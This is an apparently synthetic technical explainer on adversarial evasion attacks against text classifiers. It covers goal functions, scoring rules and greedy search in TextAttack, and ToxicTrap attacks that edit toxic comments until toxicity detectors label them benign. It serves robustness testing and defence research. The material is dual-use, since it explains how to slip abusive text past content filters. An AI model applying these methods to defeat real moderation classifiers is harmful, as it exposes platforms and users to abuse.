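# Greedy search and goal functions for adversarial attacks on text classifiers

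## What an attack on a text classifier consists of

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. An adversarial attack makes small edits to an input until the predicted label changes, even though a reader would still give the text its original label. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. An adversarial example is an edited text that meets the attack's goal and follows its rules on permissible edits. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion", because they alter the input to a finished model, and distinguishes them from "poisoning", which tampers with a model during training.

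A neural classifier typically starts by computing a logit for each label, which is a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to one. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. If a review has a logit of 4.6 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the exponentials are about 99.5 and 1, so the probability of "positive" is 99.5/100.5, or 99%. If edits narrow the gap between the logits to 2, that probability drops to 88%, and at a gap of 0 it is 50%. The label stays "positive" until the logit for "negative" becomes the higher of the two. An attacker who can see the probability can therefore tell whether an edit helped even when the label hasn't changed.

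*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a successful attack on a sentiment classifier that uses BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. The classifier labels the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" makes the classifier label the review negative with a confidence that rounds to 100%, though any reader would still see it as positive.

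### Why text is harder to attack than images

Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which loses any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how changes of that size can still add up. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average magnitude of m. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the output rises by ε × m × n. This total grows with the size of the image, while each value still moves by only ε. With 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.0035 (just under 1/255), the output rises by 5.25, enough to overturn a logit gap of 4.6. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly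 enough for the same method to work, and it did fool a range of them.

The smallest possible edit to a text is one character, which a reader can see, so text has no equivalent of a pixel change below 1/255. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that every change to a text is perceptible and that replacing a single word can drastically alter its meaning. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", which changes the sentiment, so a classifier that switches its label is correct. An attack on text therefore aims for edits that don't change the label a reader would give. Software cannot check this directly, so text attacks rely on automatic substitutes such as similarity scores, and their results depend heavily on how strict those substitutes are.

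### The four components

Morris and colleagues split every attack into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method.

| Component | Takes in | Returns | In the film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | The victim model's output for a text | Success or failure, and a score | Any label other than "positive" is a success |
| Transformation | A text | A list of edited texts | "Perfect" becomes "Spotless", "Flawless" and so on |
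| Constraints | An earlier version of the text and an edited one | Pass or fail | The new word must be close in meaning and also an adjective |
| Search method | The original text with its score | The last text it reached, with its score | Chooses which word to replace and which replacement to keep |

The goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded and computes a score that the search tries to increase. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The transformation may generate replacements with a thesaurus, a language model or deliberate typing errors, and constraints then discard the unsuitable ones.

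The division is useful because many published attacks differ in only one component, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) noted in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. When two attacks differ in several components, their success rates are hard to compare, because a higher rate could come from a better search, a better transformation or just looser constraints. The documentation of TextAttack, the software library that Morris and colleagues built around these components, warns users against comparing its ready-made attacks directly for this reason.

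A recent example is GAversary, from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026). In its best case, it cut a victim model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack called BAE cut it to 27.6%. But GAversary changed almost twice as many words, and it has no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning, whereas the library's version of BAE requires a minimum sentence similarity. Some of GAversary's advantage may well be due to its looser constraints, but these accuracy figures aren't enough to tell how much.

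### The formal problem and the need to search

Write x for the original text, y for its correct label and F for the victim model, so that F(x) is the predicted label. Following Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, the search space S(x) contains every text that the transformation can produce from x and that satisfies all the constraints C₁ to Cₘ:

S(x) = { x′ : the transformation can turn x into x′, and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₘ(x, x′) all hold }

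The attack's task is then:

find x′ in S(x) such that G(x′) = 1

Here G is the success test, which equals 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. In an untargeted attack, G(x′) = 1 means that F(x′) ≠ y. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) instead required F(x′) ≠ F(x) and a minimum similarity between x and x′. The two inequalities are equivalent when the victim model labels the original correctly, and Alzantot and colleagues, for example, attacked only such inputs.

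The obvious way to solve this problem is to try every text in S(x). Suppose that the input has W words and that each word has T possible replacements. Each position then offers T + 1 choices, because the original word may also stay. The choices multiply across positions, and subtracting the one combination that changes nothing leaves

(T + 1)^W − 1

edited texts. For the five-word film review with ten replacements per word, that is 11^5 − 1 = 161,050, which a patient tester could work through. For 20 words, the average length in a common collection of one-sentence film reviews, it is 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20. At a million predictions per second, checking them all would take about 21 million years. Constraints remove some of these texts, but rarely enough to make a full check possible on inputs of ordinary length.

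Texts with many edits make up most of that number. The same 20-word review has only 200 versions with one replaced word, 19,000 with two, and 1.14 million with three. Search methods therefore start from small edits and build on the ones that raise the score. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues that produced the "Spotless" example, ranks the words by importance and replaces them in that order.

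As Yoo and colleagues noted, such heuristic searches cannot guarantee an optimal solution, and they may miss an adversarial example that exists. If an attack fails on an input, that does not prove that no adversarial example exists for it.

### What the tester can see

Search methods also differ in the information they need from the victim model. With full access to the model's weights (a "white-box" attack), a tester can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in the input. Alzantot and colleagues wrote that no one can compute a gradient with respect to words, since words are discrete. HotFlip, an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, gets around this by representing each character as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position for that character. Swapping one character for another moves the 1, and the difference between the gradients at the two positions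 estimates how much the swap would raise the model's error. A single forward and backward pass through the model gives estimates for every possible swap, whereas a tester without gradients would need a separate prediction for each. The estimates are inexact because they treat the model as linear around the current text.

A tester who doesn't have the model's weights sends it texts and works from its outputs. Each request for a prediction is a query. If the outputs include probabilities, the attack is called "score-based", as are most greedy attacks on text. For example, if replacing "Perfect" with "Flawless" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 90%, the label would stay the same, but the drop would show that the search was making progress.

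An attacker who sees only the label can't distinguish a near miss from a useless edit, since both return "positive". *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that works backwards from a mislabelled text. The attack first swaps in random synonyms, for up to 30% of the words, until the label changes. It then restores original words wherever the label stays wrong without the swap. Finally, it looks for replacements that bring the text closer in meaning to the original, keeping only versions that the victim model still mislabels.

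Some attacks are not guided by the victim model's outputs. Transfer attacks build adversarial examples against a substitute model, then try them on the victim model. *Learning to Attack* (2020) adds a category of "blind" attacks, which use no information about the victim model.

Researchers disagree about which setting is realistic. Maheshwary and colleagues considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can see confidence scores, but NIST describes cloud services where a query may return either labels or confidence scores. The realistic setting depends on what the service returns. People testing their own classifier can use any level of access, and NIST argues for the strongest because it measures vulnerability to a worst-case adversary. Good results against label-only attacks are weak evidence that a classifier would withstand an attacker who has obtained the weights.

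Three numbers summarise how an attack went:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example.
- **Perturbed word percentage:** the share of an input's words that the attack changed, which is one in five, or 20%, for the film review.
- **Query count:** the number of predictions that the attack requests from the victim model.

### Origins and uses

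Adversarial examples predate modern neural networks, and NIST traces those for spam filters back to 2004. Several attacks on neural text classifiers appeared in 2017 and 2018. HotFlip, from December 2017, used gradients to choose character swaps. A month later, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepWordBug, which needs no gradients. It scores words by their effect on the prediction and misspells the highest-ranked ones. In April 2018 Alzantot and colleagues introduced a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of edited texts, recombines the most promising and swaps in further synonyms. Greedy synonym attacks followed in 2019, including TextFooler and PWWS (Ren and colleagues). Each attack had its own code, and researchers often tested them on different data and victim models. In 2020 TextAttack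 reimplemented 16 attacks from shared parts, so that a researcher could change one part, such as the search method, and keep everything else fixed. It works with classifiers from any software framework because it needs only a function that takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions (Morris, Yoo and Qi, 2020).

The most direct reason to run these attacks is to test a model. Test accuracy measures performance on typical inputs, whereas an attack searches for inputs close to those on which the model fails. The same tools can also test a defence. *RTD-Guard* (2026) used TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, all through TextAttack, to evaluate a method for detecting adversarial text.

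Attacks also let researchers compare models. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a robustness benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, includes edits from DeepWordBug and TextFooler. But newer models may react quite differently from the classifiers of 2018. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic edits to a single text barely affect Jev, a recent decision model. This result covers only one model, but it is a good reason not to assume that the high success rates in early papers still apply.

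The remaining use of an attack is to produce training data. In adversarial training, developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set, hoping the model will resist similar attacks. Early results conflict. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new examples throughout training and cut HotFlip's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, and their model also made slightly fewer errors on unedited text. Alzantot and colleagues added a single batch of 1,000 examples, and their model learned to classify nearly all of them correctly but became no more robust on the test set. The fixed batch may explain the difference, though the two teams also used different kinds of edit.

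Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier that scored 77.3% on unedited reviews and 2.2% under attack by TextFooler. Training on TextFooler's examples raised the score under attack to 29.6% but lowered the score on unedited reviews to 61.9%.

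## Defining success for a classifier with one label per text

A goal function's success test returns only 1 for success or 0 for failure, so it cannot distinguish between failures, which are ranked by a score instead. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* describes this score as "the heuristic score that we want to maximize".

If none of the 200 one-word replacements in the 20-word film review changes the predicted label, the search must use the score alone to choose which version to keep and edit further. A badly chosen score can therefore make an attack fail on an input even though an adversarial example exists for it.

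### Three ways to compute the score

Write F_y(x′), with a subscript, for the probability that the victim model assigns to label y when it reads the edited text x′. For untargeted attacks, Yoo and colleagues used

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

where y is the correct label of the original text. The score rises towards 1 as the correct label loses probability, and it does not depend on which other labels gain. Many attacks instead try to raise the model's loss on the correct label, as Roth and colleagues noted. With the usual loss, −log F_y(x′), this ranks texts in the same order.

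A targeted attack has to raise the probability of one particular label t, so TextAttack uses that probability as the score:

score(x′) = F_t(x′)

A third score compares the correct label with its strongest rival. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, took it from an attack on image classifiers:

score(x′) = −max( log F_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of log F_j(x′), −κ )

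The inner maximum selects the most probable wrong label. The margin is the correct label's log-probability minus that of this wrong label. It is positive when the correct label is more probable, zero at a tie, and negative when the wrong label is more probable. The minus sign at the front makes the score rise as the margin falls. The confidence parameter κ (kappa), which is zero or more, caps the score.

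Because softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The film review with a logit gap of 4.6 therefore has a margin score of −4.6. The table shows how edits to the review close the gap and then reverse it, with κ set to 3.

| Logit gap in favour of "positive" | Probability of "positive" | 1 − F_y | Margin score |
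|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2 |
| −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3 |

The ceiling applies in the last row. At κ = 3 the score stops rising once the rival is about 20 times as probable as the correct label (e³ ≈ 20). At κ = 0 every text the classifier mislabels scores exactly 0, so the score can't rank these texts. κ has little influence on an attack that stops at the first wrong label, since it only affects the choice among candidates that flip the label in the same round. A tester who wants to find confident errors has to change the success test as well as κ.

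### Why the scores can disagree with three or more labels

With two labels, the other label's probability is 1 − F_y, so the margin is log(F_y / (1 − F_y)), which falls whenever F_y falls. The probability score and the margin score therefore rank texts in the same order, apart from ties at the ceiling. A score of 1 − F_y above 0.5 means that the label has flipped, so if any candidate flips the label, the top-scoring one does.

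With K labels, the correct label is certain to win only if its probability is above 1/2. It is certain to lose only below 1/K, because the other labels then average more than 1/K. Anywhere between 1/K and 1/2, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For three labels that range runs from 0.33 to 0.50, and both texts in this invented example fall inside it:

| | Correct label | First rival | Second rival | 1 − F_y | Margin score | Label flipped? |
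|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.29 | No |
| Text B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.11 | Yes |

The probability score ranks A above B, yet only B is a success. The margin score ranks B first, as it always does with a flipped text, because a text can only reach a positive margin score by flipping the label. (The 0.11 assumes that κ is at least that large. At κ = 0, B would score 0 and still rank first.)

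Whether the wrong ranking affects the attack depends on how the search uses the success test. In Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode for greedy and beam search, the search scores all candidates and tests only the highest-scoring one. TextAttack's beam search does the same. Given A and B, it would test A, find the label unchanged and continue. A greedy search that keeps one text per round would discard B. A beam search, which keeps several, might retain B but would treat it only as a starting point for more edits. Either search may succeed later with more changed words than it needed, or run out of permitted edits and report a failure even though the victim model had already mislabelled B.

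TextFooler, as published by Jin and colleagues, avoids this. The attack checks the predicted label for every permitted replacement of a word. If any replacements flip the label, it returns the one whose text is most similar in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it chooses the replacement that gives the correct label the lowest probability. This procedure finds B. The check needs no extra queries because the search already gets a prediction for every candidate to score it.

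If no candidate has flipped the label, the search still has to choose which text to keep. Suppose one text has probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, with the correct label first, and another has 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The probability score ranks the second text higher because its correct label has a lower probability. But the first text flips if a further edit moves just over 0.11 from the correct label to its strongest rival, while the second needs a shift of more than 0.185. The margin score ranks the first text higher because it needs the smaller shift. That is usually a sensible choice, but it can fail if no permitted replacement raises that rival's probability.

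In targeted attacks too, a failed text can outscore a successful one. A text that gives the target label 0.40 and the correct label 0.55 has failed, but it outscores a successful text that gives the target 0.36, the correct label 0.33 and a third label 0.31. TextAttack's TargetedBonus variant adds 1 to the score whenever the predicted label is the target. The successful text then scores 1.36, and no failed text can reach 1. The bonus has no effect until a text succeeds, so it improves the choice of the final text but not the search that leads to it. The library's reference lists no untargeted version.

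### Evidence on whether the choice matters

Berger and colleagues ran all their attacks with both the probability score and the margin score, and found no difference. They attacked two BERT classifiers. One labels film reviews positive or negative. The other, trained on the SNLI collection of sentence pairs, decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

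Berger and colleagues published figures only for the margin score, but Yoo and colleagues had already attacked the same models with the probability score, under the same similarity thresholds. The two papers' results for greedy search are almost identical. On SNLI, it succeeded on 19.8% of inputs with the probability score and 19.9% with the margin score, using about seven queries either way. On film reviews, it succeeded on 20.6% with either score, using 35 queries. The results for a genetic algorithm differ more, with 516 queries on film reviews in one paper and 2,659 in the other. Since Berger and colleagues saw no effect when they switched scores themselves, that gap probably has another cause, such as a change in the code.

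For greedy search on film reviews, the agreement follows mathematically from having only two labels. It is more informative for methods that use the size of the scores as well as their order, because changing the scale could have altered those attacks even with two labels. The genetic algorithm picks texts to recombine with a probability proportional to their scores, and DiscreteZOO, an attack that Berger and colleagues designed, uses differences in score to estimate a direction in which to move.

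The scores could have ranked texts differently on SNLI, but the experiment gave little opportunity for this to affect the success rate. Under the strict constraints, a replacement needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the average word in the vocabulary had only 0.72 such neighbours. When a word has one permitted replacement, every score ranks it first. When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints, greedy search with the margin score succeeded on every input, so no score could have done better. The finding supports using either score in tests like these, but provides little evidence about harder ones.

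Neither paper tested attacks on a classifier with more than three labels. The range in which the probability score can mislead widens as the number of labels grows, because its lower end falls from 0.25 for a news classifier with four topics to 0.01 for a classifier with 100 labels. With ten labels, a classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.30 and each of the nine wrong labels about 0.08. The probability score would rank that text well above one with 0.40 for the correct label and 0.45 for a wrong label, even though the classifier already mislabels the second text. Edits can therefore score highly by spreading probability across many wrong labels without bringing any of them close to being predicted. The margin score is the safer default for a classifier with many labels, and a search should check every candidate for success whichever score it uses.

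### Settings in TextAttack that change what counts as success

By default, TextAttack's untargeted goal succeeds when the predicted label differs from the correct one. A tester can instead set a threshold, target_max_score, so that the attack succeeds once the probability of the correct label falls below it. With two labels and a threshold of 0.1, the attack succeeds only if the wrong label has a probability above 0.9. With three or more labels, the threshold test can conflict with the predicted label in both directions. At 0.42, text A from the example above would count as a success although the model still labels it correctly, and text B would count as a failure although the model labels it incorrectly. With K labels, only a threshold of 1/K or lower guarantees that the model mislabels every text counted as a success.

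The ordinary targeted goal counts as complete if either the predicted label or the correct label is the target. The second condition makes sense for an attack, since an attack towards "business" has nothing to achieve on a business story. But the goal still counts as complete if the model labels that story "sports", so anyone who uses the goal function to count texts the model labels "business" will get too high a number.

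A variant called TargetedStrict fixes this by requiring the predicted label to be the target. TextAttack then treats the business story labelled "sports" as an ordinary input and searches for edits that change its label to "business", which would correct the model's mistake. Testers who use the strict variant should therefore first remove the inputs whose correct label is the target. They should also set the target in any targeted attack, because all three targeted goals default to label 0.

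The strict goal's code can also distort probabilities in a way that is easy to miss. It checks whether each set of outputs sums to 1 to within one part in a million, and if any set in a batch fails, it applies softmax to the whole batch. This is correct for raw logits, but not for rounded probabilities. For example, if a service returns 0.98 and 0.01, which sum to 0.99, softmax turns them into 0.73 and 0.27. The predicted label stays the same, but the scores move closer together, and a text's score may depend on which other texts share its batch. Rescaling each set of probabilities to sum to 1 before passing it to the library prevents this. Rounding can also affect the margin score, because the logarithm of a probability rounded down to 0 is minus infinity.

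Other options don't use a label change as the stopping point. The "maximizable" setting replaces the yes-or-no result with a score to maximize, so beam search keeps editing after the label has changed. InputReduction deletes words while keeping the predicted label the same, down to a single word by default. This can reveal that a classifier still makes a confident prediction when a reader would have almost nothing to judge by, but the shortened texts aren't adversarial examples because they don't preserve the original text's meaning. For label-only attacks, TextAttack has a goal that uses similarity to the original in place of a probability. Classifiers that can assign several labels to one text need different goals.

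### Choosing between an untargeted and a targeted goal

The choice of goal function should depend on which error would cause harm. Consider a classifier that sorts messages to a gas company into "billing", "appointments", "gas leak" and "other". If the concern is that a leak report will go to the wrong team, any wrong label is harmful, and an untargeted attack on the leak reports is the right test. Running it on all messages would also count confusions between billing and appointments, which may be far easier to produce and matter much less.

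Suppose a classifier sorts insurance claims into "pay", "manual review" and "reject". The costly error is to pay a claim that should have been rejected, whereas a claim sent to manual review still reaches a person. This calls for a targeted attack towards "pay" on claims whose correct label is "reject". If a tester instead runs an untargeted attack on 100 such claims, and 50 end up as "manual review" and ten as "pay", the success rate is 60%, but only ten claims would be wrongly paid. Even that count may understate the possible harm, because the attack stopped on the other 50 as soon as it reached any wrong label, without searching for a change that would produce "pay". Roth and colleagues describe an untargeted attack as pushing a text towards the nearest decision boundary, which may not be the boundary with "pay".

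If only some wrong labels are harmful, a tester can run a targeted attack for each harmful label and count an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds. A custom goal that succeeds on any harmful label takes less computation because it needs only one attack per input. Its score can be a margin, the highest log-probability among the harmful labels minus the highest among all other labels.

With two labels, the untargeted and targeted goals are equivalent for any input that the model labels correctly, but the tester still has to choose which inputs to attack. For a spam filter, attacks on spam measure how much of it could get through, and attacks on legitimate mail measure how easily small edits could get it marked as spam. If the filter is robust in only one direction, a single success rate for both kinds of attack hides the difference.

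Most published results measure untargeted attacks. Of the 16 ready-made attacks that Morris and colleagues listed, 13 look for any wrong label, and of those only DeepWordBug also has a targeted version. A low success rate for TextFooler suggests that it would rarely reach a particular harmful label, because reaching that label would also have counted as a success. A high success rate doesn't show how often the attack could have reached that label.

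### Inputs that the model already gets wrong

TextAttack evaluates the original text before it starts searching. If the model has already mislabelled the text, an untargeted goal is met without any edits, and the library marks the input as skipped. Counting it as a success would confuse ordinary error with sensitivity to edits. The BERT film-review classifier that Jin and colleagues attacked was 86% accurate, so an attack that did nothing would have "succeeded" on about 14 of every 100 inputs. Those errors still matter, but they belong in the classifier's accuracy figures.

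Targeted goals don't filter out all inputs that the model already misclassifies. If the model labels a world-news story "sports" and the target is "business", neither condition of the ordinary targeted goal holds, so the search still runs. A tester who wants to measure how often edits turn a correct prediction into the target label has to remove these inputs beforehand.

Skipping inputs that the model already misclassifies requires correct labels. Testers with unlabelled data sometimes use the model's own predictions as a substitute. An untargeted attack then skips no inputs, and success means only that the prediction changed. Some of those changes will correct a wrong prediction, which should not count as damage. The same happens on a smaller scale when a dataset contains labelling mistakes that the model has learned to reproduce. The simplest way to find out how common such cases are is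 to read a sample of the successful attacks next to their originals.

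## Defining success for several labels, tagged text and other outputs

Some victim models decide on several labels separately, tag individual words, or write a sentence instead of choosing one label per text. Greedy search can still attack them because it needs only a success test and a score, but a tester has to define both for each kind of output.

Toxicity detectors, which identify abusive language, come in three forms. A binary detector labels a comment "benign" or "toxic". A multiclass detector assigns one label from a longer list, such as "benign", "offensive" and "hateful". A multi-label detector assigns each label independently, so it can mark the same comment as an insult and a threat. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) attacked all three with ToxicTrap, a set of greedy attacks built on TextAttack.

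### ToxicTrap's one-sided goal

Websites use toxicity detectors to filter out abusive comments, so Bespalov and colleagues regarded a toxic comment that passes as benign as the main weakness. Their attacks start only from toxic texts that the detector flags correctly. For binary and multiclass detectors, the success test is

F(x′) = b and F(x) ≠ b

where b is the benign label. This is a targeted attack towards "benign", and for a binary detector the score is the model's output for that label. If an edit changes a post's label from "hateful" to "offensive", the attack continues, because a filter would still stop the post.

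In one example, the attack replaced the noun in "The village idiot" with a cruder insult, and the detector's toxicity score fell from 93% to below 0.1%. The edited phrase is still abusive, so the detector is wrong. But an edit can also reach the goal by removing the abuse, in which case "benign" is correct. Bespalov and colleagues saw this with some replacements proposed by a language model. The success test uses only the victim model's output, so constraints and human readers have to catch these cases.

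### The multi-label success test and score

A multi-label model usually applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to each label's logit z. This gives each label its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. A label is "on" if its score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5.

ToxicTrap's multi-label attack succeeds if the model did not predict the benign label for the original text but predicts it, and no toxic labels, for the edited text. The test has to check all the labels because a sigmoid model can predict "benign" and "insult" together.

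Write s_l for the score of label l. The attack's score is

score(x′) = Σ s_l(x′) over the labels to raise + Σ (1 − s_l(x′)) over the labels to lower

Bespalov and colleagues used a dataset with one benign label and five toxic ones, so the score runs from 0 to 6. (Their equation uses T for the toxic labels, whereas their pseudocode uses T for the labels to raise. Copying the set from one to the other would reverse the attack.)

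Whether the benign label should matter depends on the filter. If a text turns every label off, including "benign", ToxicTrap counts the attack as a failure, but a filter that checks only the toxic labels would let the text through. Users of QData's *TextAttack-Multilabel*, a software package for these attacks, can remove the benign condition by leaving the set of labels to raise empty. The package also has a preset for the opposite error, in which the model flags a harmless comment as toxic. This preset requires all six toxic labels of the package's example model to be on at once. Many filters would block a comment with only one of them on, so the resulting success rate could greatly understate the risk of false flags.

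### When the sum ranks a failure above a success

The sum can favour the wrong text. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.5:

| | Benign | Toxic labels | Score | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.9 | Four at 0.05, one at 0.6 | 0.9 + 4 × 0.95 + 0.4 = 5.1 | No |
| Text B | 0.55 | Five at 0.45 | 0.55 + 5 × 0.55 = 3.3 | Yes |

Text A fails because the classifier still predicts one toxic label. It outscores B because the sum keeps increasing as labels move past the threshold, and those extra gains are larger than the shortfall from the one label on the wrong side.

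With this ranking, the published pseudocode can miss a successful text. It keeps the highest score so far and tests a text for success only if its score is higher. If A comes first, the highest score is 5.1 and the attack doesn't test B, but if B comes first, the attack succeeds immediately. A search that tests only the top-scoring candidate in each round would miss B in either order.

The prediction for Text A is odd, since a comment shouldn't be both benign and toxic, but less extreme predictions can cause the same error. A text with "benign" at 0.8, "insult" at 0.55 and the other four labels at 0.05 fails but scores 5.05. A text with "benign" at 0.6, "insult" at 0.45 and the other four at 0.2 succeeds but scores only 4.35. The flaw can't have prevented many successes in ToxicTrap's multi-label tests, because the attack succeeded on more than 98% of inputs with most settings. It may still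 have led to more edits than necessary.

The simplest fix is to test every permitted candidate for success, regardless of its score, as TextFooler does. The choice of score still matters until a candidate succeeds, and several other scores could replace the sum.

One is to score only the worst label:

score(x′) = min( s_b − 0.5, 0.5 − s_1, …, 0.5 − s_5 )

This score is positive exactly when the attack succeeds, so no failure can outrank a success. But it ignores progress on every other label. Suppose a comment scores 0.95 for "insult" and 0.90 for "obscene". An edit that lowers "obscene" to 0.30 leaves the score unchanged, although the attack needs that change too. TextAttack also uses the goal function's score to rank words by importance, so the obscene word could appear to have no importance.

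Adding up the shortfalls avoids this:

score(x′) = −[ max(0, 0.5 − s_b) + Σ max(0, s_t − 0.5) over the toxic labels t ]

Every label on the wrong side of its threshold lowers the score, and labels on the right side don't affect it. Successes score 0 and failures score less, except for texts exactly on a threshold. This score is probably the best default for a multi-label attack, but all successes tie, so the search needs another criterion, such as similarity to the original, to choose among them.

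A third option keeps the sum and adds a bonus for success, as TextAttack's TargetedBonus goal does. Its bonus of 1 is too small here, because text B would reach only 4.3. With L labels and a threshold of ε for labels to raise (and 1 − ε for labels to lower), every success scores more than Lε before the bonus, while a failure can score up to L − 1 + ε. To rank every success above every failure, the bonus must be at least (L − 1)(1 − ε), which is 2.5 for six labels and a threshold of 0.5.

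| Scoring rule | Text A (failure) | Text B (success) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Sum with a bonus of 1 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Sum with a bonus of 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Worst label | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Shortfalls | −0.1 | 0 |

Bespalov and colleagues compared search methods, transformations and constraints, but used only the sum for multi-label attacks, so their experiments don't show which rule yields the most adversarial examples.

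Multi-label scores also need their own output processing. TextAttack's goals for one label per text apply softmax to outputs that don't sum to 1. With six sigmoid scores, the largest value softmax could return is e/(e + 5), or 0.35, so the benign label could never reach the threshold. Applying the sigmoid twice turns a score of 0 into 0.5, so no toxic label can fall below the threshold. In both cases the reported success rate would be 0%, which a tester could mistake for perfect robustness.

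### Suppressing a type of named entity

Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and tags them by type, such as person, organisation or place. Several attacks on classifiers carry over to it, and *SeqAttack* (2021) found that edits to characters and to words were the most effective. Success is harder to define, though, because the output covers many words and an edit can change the tagged words themselves. If an attack replaces a person's name with "someone", a model that no longer finds a person is correct. One way to avoid this problem is to edit only the words around the names. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, targeted the words that are most informative for recognising the entities.

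TextAttack includes a goal function for suppressing one entity type. Its documentation describes the aim as reducing the total confidence of all entities whose tag ends in a given suffix, such as "PER" for person. That suffix covers both "B-PER", which many models use for the first word of a name, and "I-PER", which they use for the words after it.

The code does not match that description. For "Maria Lopez joined Siemens", suppose the model tags "Maria" and "Lopez" as a person with confidences of 0.99 and 0.98. TextAttack computes a score of 1.97, and its success test is −score < 0, which is true. If an edit then stops the model from tagging either word as a person, the score drops to 0 and the test returns false. The test therefore reports success when the model finds the person and failure when it doesn't. The sign of the score may suit the library's differential-evolution search, which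 uses a minimisation routine, but the success test is wrong with any search.

Even with the sign fixed, a total may be the wrong measure. Suppose a hospital uses a model to black out patients' names before sharing its records. One missed name in a letter is a privacy breach, even if the model finds three others. An attack should therefore count as successful if the model misses any name that is still in the text. The search can use a score of 1 minus the lowest confidence among those names, which directs it to the name that is easiest to hide.

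### Numbers and generated text

If a model returns a single number and the correct answer is stored as a decimal, TextAttack's untargeted goal treats the task as regression. The score is the distance between the output and the correct value, and the attack succeeds at a distance of 0.5 or more. That's half a star for a model that predicts ratings from 1 to 5, but it would rarely matter on a scale of 0 to 100. A tester should set the threshold to the smallest error that matters in practice.

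For translation models, TextAttack offers three goals that compare the output with a reference text:

- Minimising BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. The default target is 0.
- Avoiding overlap, which requires a different word at every position. This goal comes from an attack called Seq2Sick.
- Maximising Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

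The BLEU goal requires only that the model's output be a string, so it works for any model that turns text into text, as Morris and colleagues pointed out.

None of these goals measures whether the output is wrong. For the reference "Do not take this with alcohol", the output "Do take this with alcohol" has a Levenshtein distance of 4 and reverses the advice, while the harmless "Never take this with alcohol" has a distance of 6. With the overlap goal, one extra word at the start shifts all the others, so "Today the train leaves at noon" has no word in the same position as "The train leaves at noon", although it contains the whole sentence. A synonym in the source text may also correctly change a word in the translation. Success rates for generated text therefore mean little until someone has checked a sample of the outputs.

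When a language model classifies text by generating a label, a tester with access to its logits can take those for the permitted answers, apply softmax to them alone and use an ordinary classification goal. Without that access, the tester has to extract the label from the generated text and decide how to treat an answer without one. Counting an answer without a label as an error is reasonable if it would break the surrounding software, but it's worth reporting separately because a formatting failure is a different problem from a wrong label.

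### Goals that keep the predicted label

Some attacks cause trouble without changing a prediction. Suppose the gas company's message classifier passes any message with a confidence below 90% to a member of staff. Edits that lower the confidence could overload the staff even if every label stayed correct. The success test for such an attack is

F(x′) = y and F_y(x′) < 0.9

TextAttack's untargeted goal with a probability threshold checks only the second condition, so it would also count messages whose label had changed as successes. The usual score, 1 − F_y, tends to steer the search toward such messages, since it's highest for texts that the model confidently mislabels. Adding a constraint that discards those texts solves this.

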